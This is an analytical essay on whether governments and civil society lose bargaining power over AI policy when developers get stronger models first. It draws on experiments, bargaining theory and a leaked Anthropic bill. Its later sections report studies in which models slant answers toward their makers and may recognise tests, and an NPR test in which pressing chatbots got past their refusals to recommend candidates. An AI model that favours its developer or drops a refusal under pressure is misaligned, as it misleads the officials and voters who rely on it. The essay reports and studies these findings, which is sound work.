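*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks such as proposing and marketing a new product, graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 about 40% higher, and the weaker consultants gained most. In another task, consultants had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The figures were misleading unless the consultants also used interviews with managers. About 84% of those working without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it.

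The second task is more like strategy, and the AI misled trained consultants on it. A current model would very likely solve that case, but it would make mistakes on other problems, and users would have no more warning of them than the consultants did.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues measured how AI advice affected business results. They gave a random group of small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

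Weaker consultants gained most in one trial, while weaker business owners lost in the other. A likely reason is that the consultants all had the same well-defined assignment, whereas the business owners had to decide what to ask and which suggestions to follow. A ministry or a small charity has to make the same decisions. If it tends to ask the wrong questions, it may benefit less from a stronger model than from running its office better.

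A 2025 trial is less favourable to AI advice, but it is also weaker evidence. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that they had asked more than 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecast with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse. However, all the forecasts concerned one company's shares, so the optimistic ones could have been more accurate if Nvidia had had a good month.

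The closest comparison of a stronger adviser with a weaker one is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. Their 991 participants answered forecasting questions with help from either GPT-4 Turbo or an older, weaker model. Those with GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate. But the researchers had also told the older model not to give numerical predictions, so the difference can't be due entirely to its age. They also told one version of GPT-4 Turbo to be overconfident and ignore base rates, yet it helped people about as much as the version with good instructions. Participants may have benefited mainly from having something to argue with, in which case the quality of the advice mattered less than one would expect.

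### An experiment that would settle it

A better trial would randomly give the same policy teams a current model for some cases and an older one for others. It would not need a group without AI, which has become hard to maintain. METR (2026) tried to compare software developers' work with and without AI, using 57 participants whom it paid \$50 an hour. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task they submitted, but selection effects became so severe that it had to rethink the design. People who rely on AI have good reason to avoid a study that may take it away, or to leave out the tasks where they would miss it most. They would probably object much less to using a model from six months ago.

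Each team would work on a series of real decisions through an interface that hid which model it had. Both models would have the same documents, search tools and spending limit. For each decision, the team would write a recommendation and give probabilities for what would follow from it and from the main alternative. An editor would put all the recommendations into one format, and experienced officials would grade them without knowing which model had contributed. The graders should be people, since models tend to grade their own work higher than other work.

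Comparing two public models would show how much a lag matters, but not how large an advantage developers' staff have now. To measure that, some teams would need the developer's best internal model, which only the developer could supply. The developer might not welcome a study that could show how large its advantage was.

Scoring the outcomes would be the hardest part, because the ministry would see only the results of the option it chose. When two teams recommended different options and officials considered both acceptable, the officials could pick one at random. Over many cases, that would show whether the newer model's recommendations turned out better. Local authorities could do this with decisions they make often, such as how to schedule inspections or word a letter about unpaid tax, and a few hundred authorities could supply the necessary 400 cases for each model within a year. No government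 would choose a national AI law at random, so for decisions of that size the trial would have to rely on the blind grades, the forecasts that could be scored later, and war games against experienced human players.

The grades might not match the outcomes. If officials preferred the newer model's memos but its recommendations worked no better, the newer model would mainly be a more persuasive writer, and a ministry would lose little by waiting for it. If the outcomes were also better, the most useful result would be how much they improved per month of the gap between the two models. Both models would be obsolete by the time the outcomes were known, but governments could use that rate to estimate how much a lag would worsen their outcomes with later models.

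## How better advice could shift bargaining power over AI policy

A stronger adviser gives a party more bargaining power only if it moves an agreement or rule towards what that party wants. It could do this by predicting what the other side will accept, producing legal text and evidence faster, or finding a better alternative in case talks fail. Developers also have an advantage that doesn't depend on advice, because they know first what the next model can do.

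### Where advice helps and where inside information is enough

Each party to a negotiation has a limit beyond which it would rather have no agreement. A stronger adviser can estimate the other side's limit more closely from past deals, financial filings and public statements. Inside information can replace the adviser, since one remark from somebody who has seen a developer's launch plan may be more useful than many simulations. Governments reveal more about their limits than companies do. US agencies usually have to explain their rules, so a developer can learn much about an agency's limit with an ordinary model or a few hours of a lawyer's time. Companies publish nothing similar about how much regulation they would accept.

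An organisation can produce text and evidence faster with a good AI adviser, even without the newest model or inside information. Public models can already turn a policy idea into draft clauses or sort two thousand consultation responses, and people have to check the results of any model. The larger difference is between organisations that use public models heavily and those that can't afford to.

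A stronger adviser might help most with working out what a party will do if the talks fail. A developer could launch in other countries first, redesign a product so that the rule doesn't apply, or sue. A regulator might find an unused power in an old statute. Finding such options takes a wide search and some invention, and Epoch's finding that models tend to reuse existing ideas is a reason to doubt how much an adviser would help. A good alternative changes which terms a party will accept. If a developer finds that launching abroad first would be no worse for it than 35 days of testing at home, it will refuse a longer testing period.

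A developer needs only inside information to know what its next model can do. A bill might cover models with an ability that legislators think is years away. If the developer's staff have already seen that ability in an unreleased model, the developer can ask for a higher threshold before anyone else sees why it matters.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, saw something similar in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies. They concluded that states and the public will always still be catching up with the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the rate of progress or invest in anticipating it. The evidence is facilitators' recollections of a simulation whose rules build in many assumptions about how AI companies behave. But governments could anticipate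 new models without a better adviser, because a government testing body with early access could learn most of what it needs by examining the model.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A regulator that cannot compel testing needs a developer to agree to a testing period of at least 20 days. The developer would accept up to 60 days, but the regulator thinks the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60. The regulator makes one demand, which the developer accepts or refuses.

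If the regulator demands $x$ days and the developer accepts, the regulator gains $x-20$ days over its minimum. The chance of acceptance is $(60-x)/40$, so the average gain is

$$\frac{(x-20)(60-x)}{40}$$

This is largest when $x$ is 40. The developer accepts, and the regulator never finds out that it could have had 60 days.

Now suppose an adviser narrows the range to between 50 and 60 days. The best demand is then 50, which the developer is sure to accept. A demand of 55 would bring five more days but fail half the time. The adviser has therefore got the regulator ten extra days of testing.

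An adviser this precise would sometimes report worse news. The table shows the regulator's best demand for each ten-day range the adviser might report.

| Developer's limit (days) | Best demand | Chance of agreement | Regulator's average gain (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 (no adviser) | 40 | 50% | 10 |
| 20 to 30 | 25 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 30 to 40 | 30 | 100% | 10 |
| 40 to 50 | 40 | 100% | 20 |
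| 50 to 60 | 50 | 100% | 30 |

The four narrow ranges are equally likely beforehand, so the adviser raises the regulator's average gain from 10 days to about 15.6. The developer's average gain, measured as the number of days between the agreed period and its limit, falls only from 5 to about 4.1. Most of the regulator's improvement comes from negotiations that would otherwise have failed, because the chance of agreement rises from 50% to 87.5%.

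The adviser doesn't have to be very reliable either. Suppose it reports a limit of 50 to 60 days, and when it is wrong, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 50 days. Fifty days is still the best demand as long as the adviser is right at least half the time.

With the roles reversed, the developer makes the single offer. It will accept up to 60 days and thinks the regulator's minimum could be anywhere from 20 to 60. By the same calculation it offers 40 days, and the regulator accepts. If the developer's adviser narrows that estimate to between 20 and 30, the developer offers 30 instead. So the same parties, with the same needs, could end up with 50 days of testing or 30, depending on who makes the offer and who has the good adviser.

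If both had excellent advisers, both would know that any period from 20 to 60 days was acceptable. They would still have to bargain over the exact period, however good their predictions were. The result would depend on who could wait longer, who could make the last offer, and what each could do without the other.

### Regulating a company that knows more

A regulator faces a similar problem when it sets prices for a monopoly and only the company knows its costs. If reporting higher costs earns the company a higher price, it will exaggerate them. In Baron and Myerson's solution, from *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), the regulator bases both the price and a subsidy on the cost the company reports, and sets them so that the company does best by reporting honestly. This requires letting a low-cost company earn extra profit, because otherwise it would pretend to have high costs.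 An adviser that narrows the regulator's uncertainty about costs reduces the extra profit the regulator has to allow.

A regulator could apply the same idea to testing by offering developers a choice of terms. One option might be 50 days of testing with quick approval of later updates, and another might be 25 days with government inspectors on site after release. A developer that can easily wait would choose the first, revealing its patience to a regulator whose adviser would otherwise have had to guess it. A well-designed choice therefore partly substitutes for a stronger model.

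Baron and Myerson also discuss a simpler scheme, in which the regulator lets the company set its price and gives it the full social benefit of its activity. The company would then set the price a fully informed regulator would have chosen, but it would keep all the gains, which is hard to defend to voters.

Regulators often can't offer subsidies. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, found conditions under which a simple price cap is the best rule in that situation. Sometimes the best cap is too low for high-cost companies to operate. The 40-day demand has the same drawback, since a developer willing to accept at most 35 days would refuse it, even though both sides would have preferred 30 days to nothing.

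A real regulator may not know that every limit from 20 to 60 days is equally likely. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop probabilities and look for a policy that works fairly well whatever the truth is. In the testing example, this approach also leads to a demand of 40 days, which leaves the regulator at most 20 days worse off than if it had known the developer's limit. No other single demand gives as good a guarantee.

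Private knowledge does not always give a company an advantage, either. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) considers a company that knows more about its customers than the regulator does. The regulator can get the company to use that knowledge entirely in the public interest if each extra unit costs more to make than the last, but can get no benefit from it if each extra unit costs less.

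### How much officials can learn from a developer

The simplest way to find out what a model can do, or how long it takes to test, is to ask its developer. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a well-informed party advising someone whose aims differ from its own reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

Suppose only the developer knows how many days of testing it takes to catch nearly all of a model's serious faults. The regulator thinks the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and wants testing to last exactly as long as the true number. The developer wants five days less. For both, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the actual testing period and the one they prefer. If the regulator believed any number it heard, the developer would always take off five days. The regulator would expect this and add them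 back, and no exact number would be credible.

Because the developer's and regulator's aims differ by five days, the most the developer can credibly convey is whether the number is below or above 40. If it reports "below", the regulator sets 20 days, the middle of the lower range, and if it reports "above", the regulator sets 50. When the true number is exactly 40, the developer would like 35 days, which is equally far from 20 and 50, so it has no reason to mislead in either direction.

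According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an informed party can reveal everything to a listener who shares its aims, but a listener with directly opposed aims can learn nothing useful from its reports. Developers and regulators usually fall somewhere between these extremes, since neither wants a model to cause a disaster.

Sensible officials discount what a developer tells them, which limits how much its inside information helps it persuade them. But discounting also harms the public, because officials may allow 50 days for tests that needed only 41. Officials with their own test results wouldn't have to guess, so testing access can shift bargaining power even if nobody uses the model as an adviser.

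### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbying can affect policy without changing anyone's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, tries to explain why lobbyists spend so much time on legislators who already agree with them. A legislator cares about many issues but has few staff. When a lobbyist supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues will vote, one of those issues takes less effort from the legislator's staff, so the legislator does more on it. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a subsidy.

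AI makes the subsidy cheaper to supply. A developer could give ten friendly offices ten different drafts, each fitted to the member's district and committee, for little more than the cost of one. AI also makes the subsidy less valuable to anyone who already has an AI adviser. A congressional office that can produce a usable first draft in a day with a public model has less reason to start from a company's text. The model only has to be good enough for the office's own lawyers to finish the draft, so it can be weaker than the developer's.

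However, legislators would still have little time to read drafts. If every interest group sends polished text, legislators may rely on people they already know, which would favor large developers because they have more lobbyists than small charities do.

### Negotiations between agents of unequal strength

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price. The seller's agent tried to maximise profit, and only it had access to the wholesale cost.

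In a comparison of strong and weak agents, DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model. When both sides used it, buyers got an average discount of 6.1% off the retail price. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than in that baseline. Sellers with weaker models took in 7% to 14% less when facing a stronger buyer, even though only the sellers knew the wholesale cost.

The largest of these losses came from GPT-3.5, which was years old. Qwen2.5-14B better shows the effect of a short lag, because it came out about four months before DeepSeek-R1. It cost buyers 1.1% and sellers 6.9%. It is also a far smaller model, so its age explains only part of the difference.

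Some agents lost money through plain mistakes. Many buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and some then paid more than the list price. A ministry's agent negotiating directly with a developer's agent could likewise reveal early on the shortest testing period the ministry would accept.

All the negotiators were AI agents, so the study couldn't show whether people on the losing side would notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to testing this. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them, with \$100 each to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two of the runs, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best public model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

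For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of \$20.05. Opus also closed about two more deals per person than Haiku. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for \$65 when Opus was selling and \$38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to be tough. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts affected how well their agents performed.

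Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was neutral. Anthropic concluded that the losing side hadn't noticed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the price gap. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This split could mean that some people did notice, but 28 people are too few to tell. In the testing example, a regulator that asked for 40 days and got them would have as little reason to complain as the person who sold the bike for \$38.

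Both experiments compared large models with much smaller ones, so they are better evidence about people who can't afford a strong model than about a ministry that gets one four months late. The participants in *Project Deal* were also colleagues who had volunteered, and some had asked their agents to be nice.

The price gaps from these markets are hard to apply to lawmaking. In a sale, two parties negotiate one price, so whatever one side gains the other loses. A bill has dozens of clauses, so a good adviser may find a trade that benefits both sides, such as a longer testing period in return for clearer liability rules. A buyer can also walk away, whereas a bill needs only a majority to become law and then binds those who voted against it. Opponents can usually read a bill before it passes and amend it afterwards. The weaker side probably does worse on average in lawmaking too, but a price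 gap of an eighth on a snowboard can't be converted into a number of days of testing.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than \$1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to make the case in a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Independent evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them.

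Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and one lawyer expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the draft didn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI. However, Hashim thought its provisions on company security and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

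The way the draft reached Congress fits Hall and Deardorff's theory well. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers wanted to see what the company's published framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic wrote it up as legislative text for a small number of offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in early December that congressional offices had asked for the text. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) printed his post in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

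These accounts contain no evidence that AI advice shaped the bill. Neither Cimino nor Amodei mentions using a model to write it, choose its terms or predict the reaction. Amodei hadn't read it, because he didn't regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. His only remark about AI help is that in 2024 Claude was too weak to be of much use with SB 1047, a long California AI safety bill that he spent hours a day on for several weeks. He presumably thinks Claude could help now, and someone on his policy team probably asked it about the 2026 draft. But this is a guess, and only the team's own records could settle the matter.

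If the team did consult a strong model, that didn't prevent a bad result. Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He was also open to rethinking the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law. In December Amodei accepted that the text overrode too much state law and should not have been packaged like a finished bill. He promised to support employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow down automated AI research, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states. He wasn't sure that Anthropic would draft legislation again, and thought an informal framework might suit Congress better. Anthropic's critics didn't need a better model than Anthropic's to move its public position a long way, because a copy of the text and an audience were enough.

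Amodei also argued that training and releasing many models gives Anthropic unique insight into how a bill would work in practice, and he asked safety advocates not to dismiss its views as self-interest. His example was the power to block a model. He wrote that agencies that can block whatever they like often become lax because nobody makes them follow a careful process, while agencies that must justify themselves to a court tend to be stricter.

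He may be right, but his example is about how government agencies behave, and a company doesn't gain special knowledge of that by releasing models. Officials could check the claim against the public record of agencies that regulate drugs, aircraft or chemicals, and an ordinary public model could help them gather the cases. The claim also supports the rule that Anthropic proposed, so by Crawford and Sobel's reasoning officials should discount it until they have checked it.

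Mowshowitz pointed out the more practical difficulty that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would then have to prove imminent danger in court with whatever that evaluator had seen. Under such a law, the developer would keep much of its information advantage even if every official had an excellent adviser.

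### Power that doesn't come from advice

A regulator with legal authority to set a testing period doesn't have to guess what a developer would accept. This authority affects negotiations even if the regulator rarely uses it. If the regulator in the worked example could block a release for 90 days when talks failed, the developer would agree to almost any shorter period. The longest period it would accept would rise from 60 days to nearly 90, a bigger change than the ten days the adviser gained. The June directive showed that the US government can take a model off the market within hours. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft would arguably have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, though Cimino said export controls and other national security powers would remain. The draft was in part an attempt to settle how much power each side would have in later disputes.

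Developers also need votes, and a good argument alone can't secure them. Amodei says he concluded in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral towards it. By his account, he drafted alternative structures for the bill, wrote much of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and tried to soften the industry's opposition. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict, and California's governor vetoed it. Those drafting its successor, SB 53, compromised until another large company besides Anthropic would at least not oppose it. These companies could hold out for concessions because of their size and political weight, whatever advice they were getting.

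Rival developers can also help officials, because they have different products and worries, and a claim that suits one may hurt another. A ministry that doubts one company's estimate of how long testing takes can ask a competitor, which knows the technology and may have no reason to protect the first company's launch date. This works less well when all the developers want the same thing, as in 2024, when by Amodei's account every large company detested SB 1047.

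Public opinion can change which AI laws are politically possible faster than advisers can redraft a bill. Hashim notes that AI safety was much less prominent in politics when legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. After a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems and public warnings from developers' employees, a weaker bill looked badly out of date. Companies also spend money to try to shape opinion. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had funded efforts to counter Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI rules.

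Governments also have things that developers want. Stix and colleagues suggest that a government could offer a company energy supplies and better security in return for information about the models it uses internally. Such a trade would reduce the developer's lead in knowing what comes next better than any prediction could. In the Intelligence Rising games, cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, through nationalisation or public-private partnerships. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that changing how companies and states develop AI takes more than information or lobbying.

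Good advice is still useful despite these forces, since an adviser can help find an undecided vote or a forgotten statute. The forces are also weaker when negotiations are private. Critics could attack Anthropic's bill because somebody leaked it, but the White House's testing framework stayed secret, so neither voters nor most legislators could object to a particular clause. In private talks like those behind the framework, a developer that knew its own release plans and could better estimate what officials would accept would have met much less resistance.

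## Whether governments and civil society could use and trust an adviser

Suppose Anthropic had given a labour ministry Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day Anthropic's own staff got it. The ministry's lawyers would have had to agree terms, its security office to approve the connection, and someone to train the staff. By the time they finished, Fable 5 might well have been on public sale, in which case early access would have gained the ministry very little.

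### Slow organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make an access gap less important. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity took decades to transform factories, largely because owners had to reorganise the work around it.

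Evidence from the US government mostly supports them. Three administrations in a row made AI adoption a priority, yet Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a handful of large agencies still accounted for much of the use. Gallup reports that federal and state workers have taken up AI rapidly over the past two years, but that the public sector still lags leading private industries. Whether and how employees use AI also depends partly on management, including trust in leadership, according to Gallup, and a newer model wouldn't change that.

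In a Google Cloud survey of federal agencies, 75% of respondents said budgets constrained AI adoption, 41% cited old computer systems and 37% cited a lack of skills. Google sells AI to these agencies and used the survey to promote a discounted version of Gemini, so it had a reason to emphasise price and less reason to ask whether officials wanted models that weren't yet on sale.

The time an agency takes to approve a model and train its staff adds to the delay in getting access. Suppose this takes 40 weeks, and the agency starts when the model goes on public sale, 15 weeks after the developer's staff began using it. The agency will be 55 weeks behind them. Getting access on the same day as the developer's staff would cut the gap to 40 weeks. Halving the time for approval and training would cut it to 35 weeks, and the agency wouldn't need the developer's help to do that.

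The same arithmetic supports the reply that slow users need early access because they take longer to prepare. However slow the agency is, each week of earlier access lets it finish a week sooner. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argued that government adoption couldn't wait, because a government that fell too far behind the private sector would be unable to respond to dangers from advanced AI. One risk is that officials do little for years and then rush to adopt AI when a crisis hits. Teams of outside experts could stand ready to help, but officials would still have to approve and buy their tools and train people to use them during the crisis.

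Most of this preparation doesn't require the newest model. An agency can train its staff, negotiate a contract and replace its old computers while using a public model. If its approval also covers later versions of the same product, the 40 weeks drop to almost zero for the next model, and the 15-week wait for access becomes the main delay. Early access is therefore most valuable to organisations that have already reduced their internal delays, such as a small policy team with a standing contract, while a ministry that has never used a frontier model would waste most of it.

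Slow adoption by governments favours developers, whose staff already know how to use their company's models and can get new ones without going through a ministry's procurement office. If organisational change is the main obstacle, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, developers would keep this advantage even if everyone got each model on the same day. Kapoor and colleagues treat such obstacles as the starting point for reform, which for a ministry would begin with faster approvals and better training.

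### Advice from a company the ministry regulates

A ministry that adopts AI successfully may end up depending on a company it regulates. The model might give slanted advice about AI policy, the company's staff might learn what the ministry has been asking, and the service might stop during a dispute.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models slant their answers in favour of the companies that made them. The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss the stories, using 25 different prompts. Other AI models graded how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. The researchers then compared how each company's models treated its own scandals and those of other companies, allowing for some stories being worse than others. They had registered the method in advance.

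On the study's scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model always defends its maker as strongly as possible and always condemns the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The graders marked answers from 1 to 5, so Anthropic's score corresponds to about a fifth of a mark.

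One prompt asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more, which is close to what a ministry might ask. A DeepSeek model was given an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. It answered no, and added that OpenAI was facing lawsuits over its own use of data. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example, and most answers would look less suspicious. The newest model was the least biased at all four companies with a measurable bias. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

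*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to ordinary advice. In one, a user was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

In another test, the user had an interesting job at one company and an offer of a duller, better-paid one at another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason to take the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Fable 5 often mentioned a possible conflict of interest when Anthropic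 was making the offer, but the other models almost never mentioned one.

The paper is real and relevant, so someone who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect bias. A briefing on a ninety-day testing rule could be biased in the same way if it cited real studies of what delays cost companies but left out equally good studies of how faulty products harm the public.

Both studies found that Claude models show some bias towards Anthropic and that Gemini doesn't favour Google, but their findings on OpenAI differ. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and so were more likely to find its faults. The biases were often small, and neither study tested advice on a draft law.

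A model can apparently score well on a test of political bias and still treat the company that built it leniently. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports Anthropic's own test of whether models treat opposing political views evenly. xAI's Grok 4 scored 96% and the two Claude models scored 95%. But in Finke and Casper's study, later Grok models showed the strongest loyalty to their maker.

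Some biases are common to models from different companies. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to put AI first when users ask for recommendations across several subjects, and also tested whether they overestimate salaries for AI jobs. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in force, but about 34% of the time when it presented the same trade-off as new. That bias would work against a ministry proposing a testing rule in a country without one, and against a developer asking for repeal once the rule was law.

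### Who sees the questions

A ministry's questions to an adviser can reveal its negotiating position. If its staff ask for dozens of scenarios with 50 days of testing and none with 90, anyone who reads the questions can guess what the ministry would settle for. A developer with that information wouldn't need its own adviser to estimate the ministry's limit.

Even when a government contract forbids the AI company from keeping any data, the company's automated filters still process each question as it arrives, and its billing records show when a ministry was busy. A charity with an ordinary subscription usually has to accept the company's standard terms.

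Developers can learn a good deal about what their users ask. When journalists questioned Anthropic about voting advice this autumn, the company replied that users asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. This doesn't mean that an employee read those conversations. A developer could count questions about a bill in the same way, though a government contract might exclude such analysis.

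### A dispute over terms of use

A government can lose an adviser over something unrelated to advice, as the conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

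In this case the government ended the service, although the developer wanted to keep its customer. The order also covered civilian agencies that had no interest in autonomous weapons. The president gave the Department of War six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that a supplier can be hard to replace once an organisation has built its work around it.

A ministry could ask for a contract that guarantees service during a dispute with the developer, but this wouldn't protect the ministry from an order by its own government. The ministry would also need a clear agreement on permitted uses. A clause permitting "any lawful purpose" gives the developer fewer grounds for refusing a request, but also removes one of the few outside checks on what officials do with the model.

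### Wrong answers about voting

Citizens already use chatbots for political advice, and the chatbots sometimes get simple facts wrong. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers put popular Google searches to seven chatbots and AI search tools, covering 63 close races in the US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

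Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and NPR also ran its own test. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active because the nonprofit did part of its research through the developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

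In a test by NPR, reporters posing as liberal and conservative voters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but when the reporters pressed them, often by saying they were in a hurry, all except Gemini gave them lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Meta said it had spent more than \$30 billion on safety and security over a decade, and SpaceX, which now runs Grok, didn't reply.

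Other tests gave mixed results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 6% of answers to generic English questions were inaccurate, 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete or unclear. CyberScoop reports that two models made no errors in follow-up tests in three states. But ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time when asked who was running in primaries for governor. A chatbot's apparent reliability therefore depends heavily on which questions testers ask and whether they count omissions as errors.

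These errors have little to do with unequal access to frontier models. Anthropic makes some of the strongest models in the world, and Claude did worst. Voters need current local information, and States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and polling places differ by state, county and precinct and change with each election. For this kind of question, a reliable source of data probably helps more than a newer model. OpenAI arranged for the nonprofit Democracy Works to supply voting information, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. That may have helped ChatGPT, although the October test didn't measure its effect.

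The test is weaker evidence about strategic advice, which depends more on judgement. But a charity that asks about a consultation deadline or an obscure procedural rule could easily get an outdated answer, and a good strategy won't help if the charity submits its evidence late.

### Making an adviser safer to rely on

Comparing advice from rival models is the easiest precaution. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers working on political subjects use systems from more than one company, or none. A ministry investigating Anthropic could ask Claude and Gemini the same questions and examine any differences in their answers. Comparison works less well when the advice concerns a rule that covers every developer, since all the developers may dislike the rule. It also doesn't correct a bias that the models share, and it lets a second company see the ministry's questions.

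Running an open-weight model on government hardware keeps the government's questions private and prevents the developer from withdrawing the model, but any bias from training remains. DeepSeek's models, which have published weights, showed more favouritism than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Installing a closed model on a secure government network also keeps the questions private, but it doesn't remove the risk of withdrawal. Claude was already running on classified networks when the Department of War fell out with Anthropic.

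Published instructions let users see what the operator asked the model to do. Fortune (2025) reports that under Anthropic's standing instructions, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that people who hold those views would accept the description as their own. But NPR's reporters easily got round the chatbots' refusals, so auditors need to check that a model follows its instructions.

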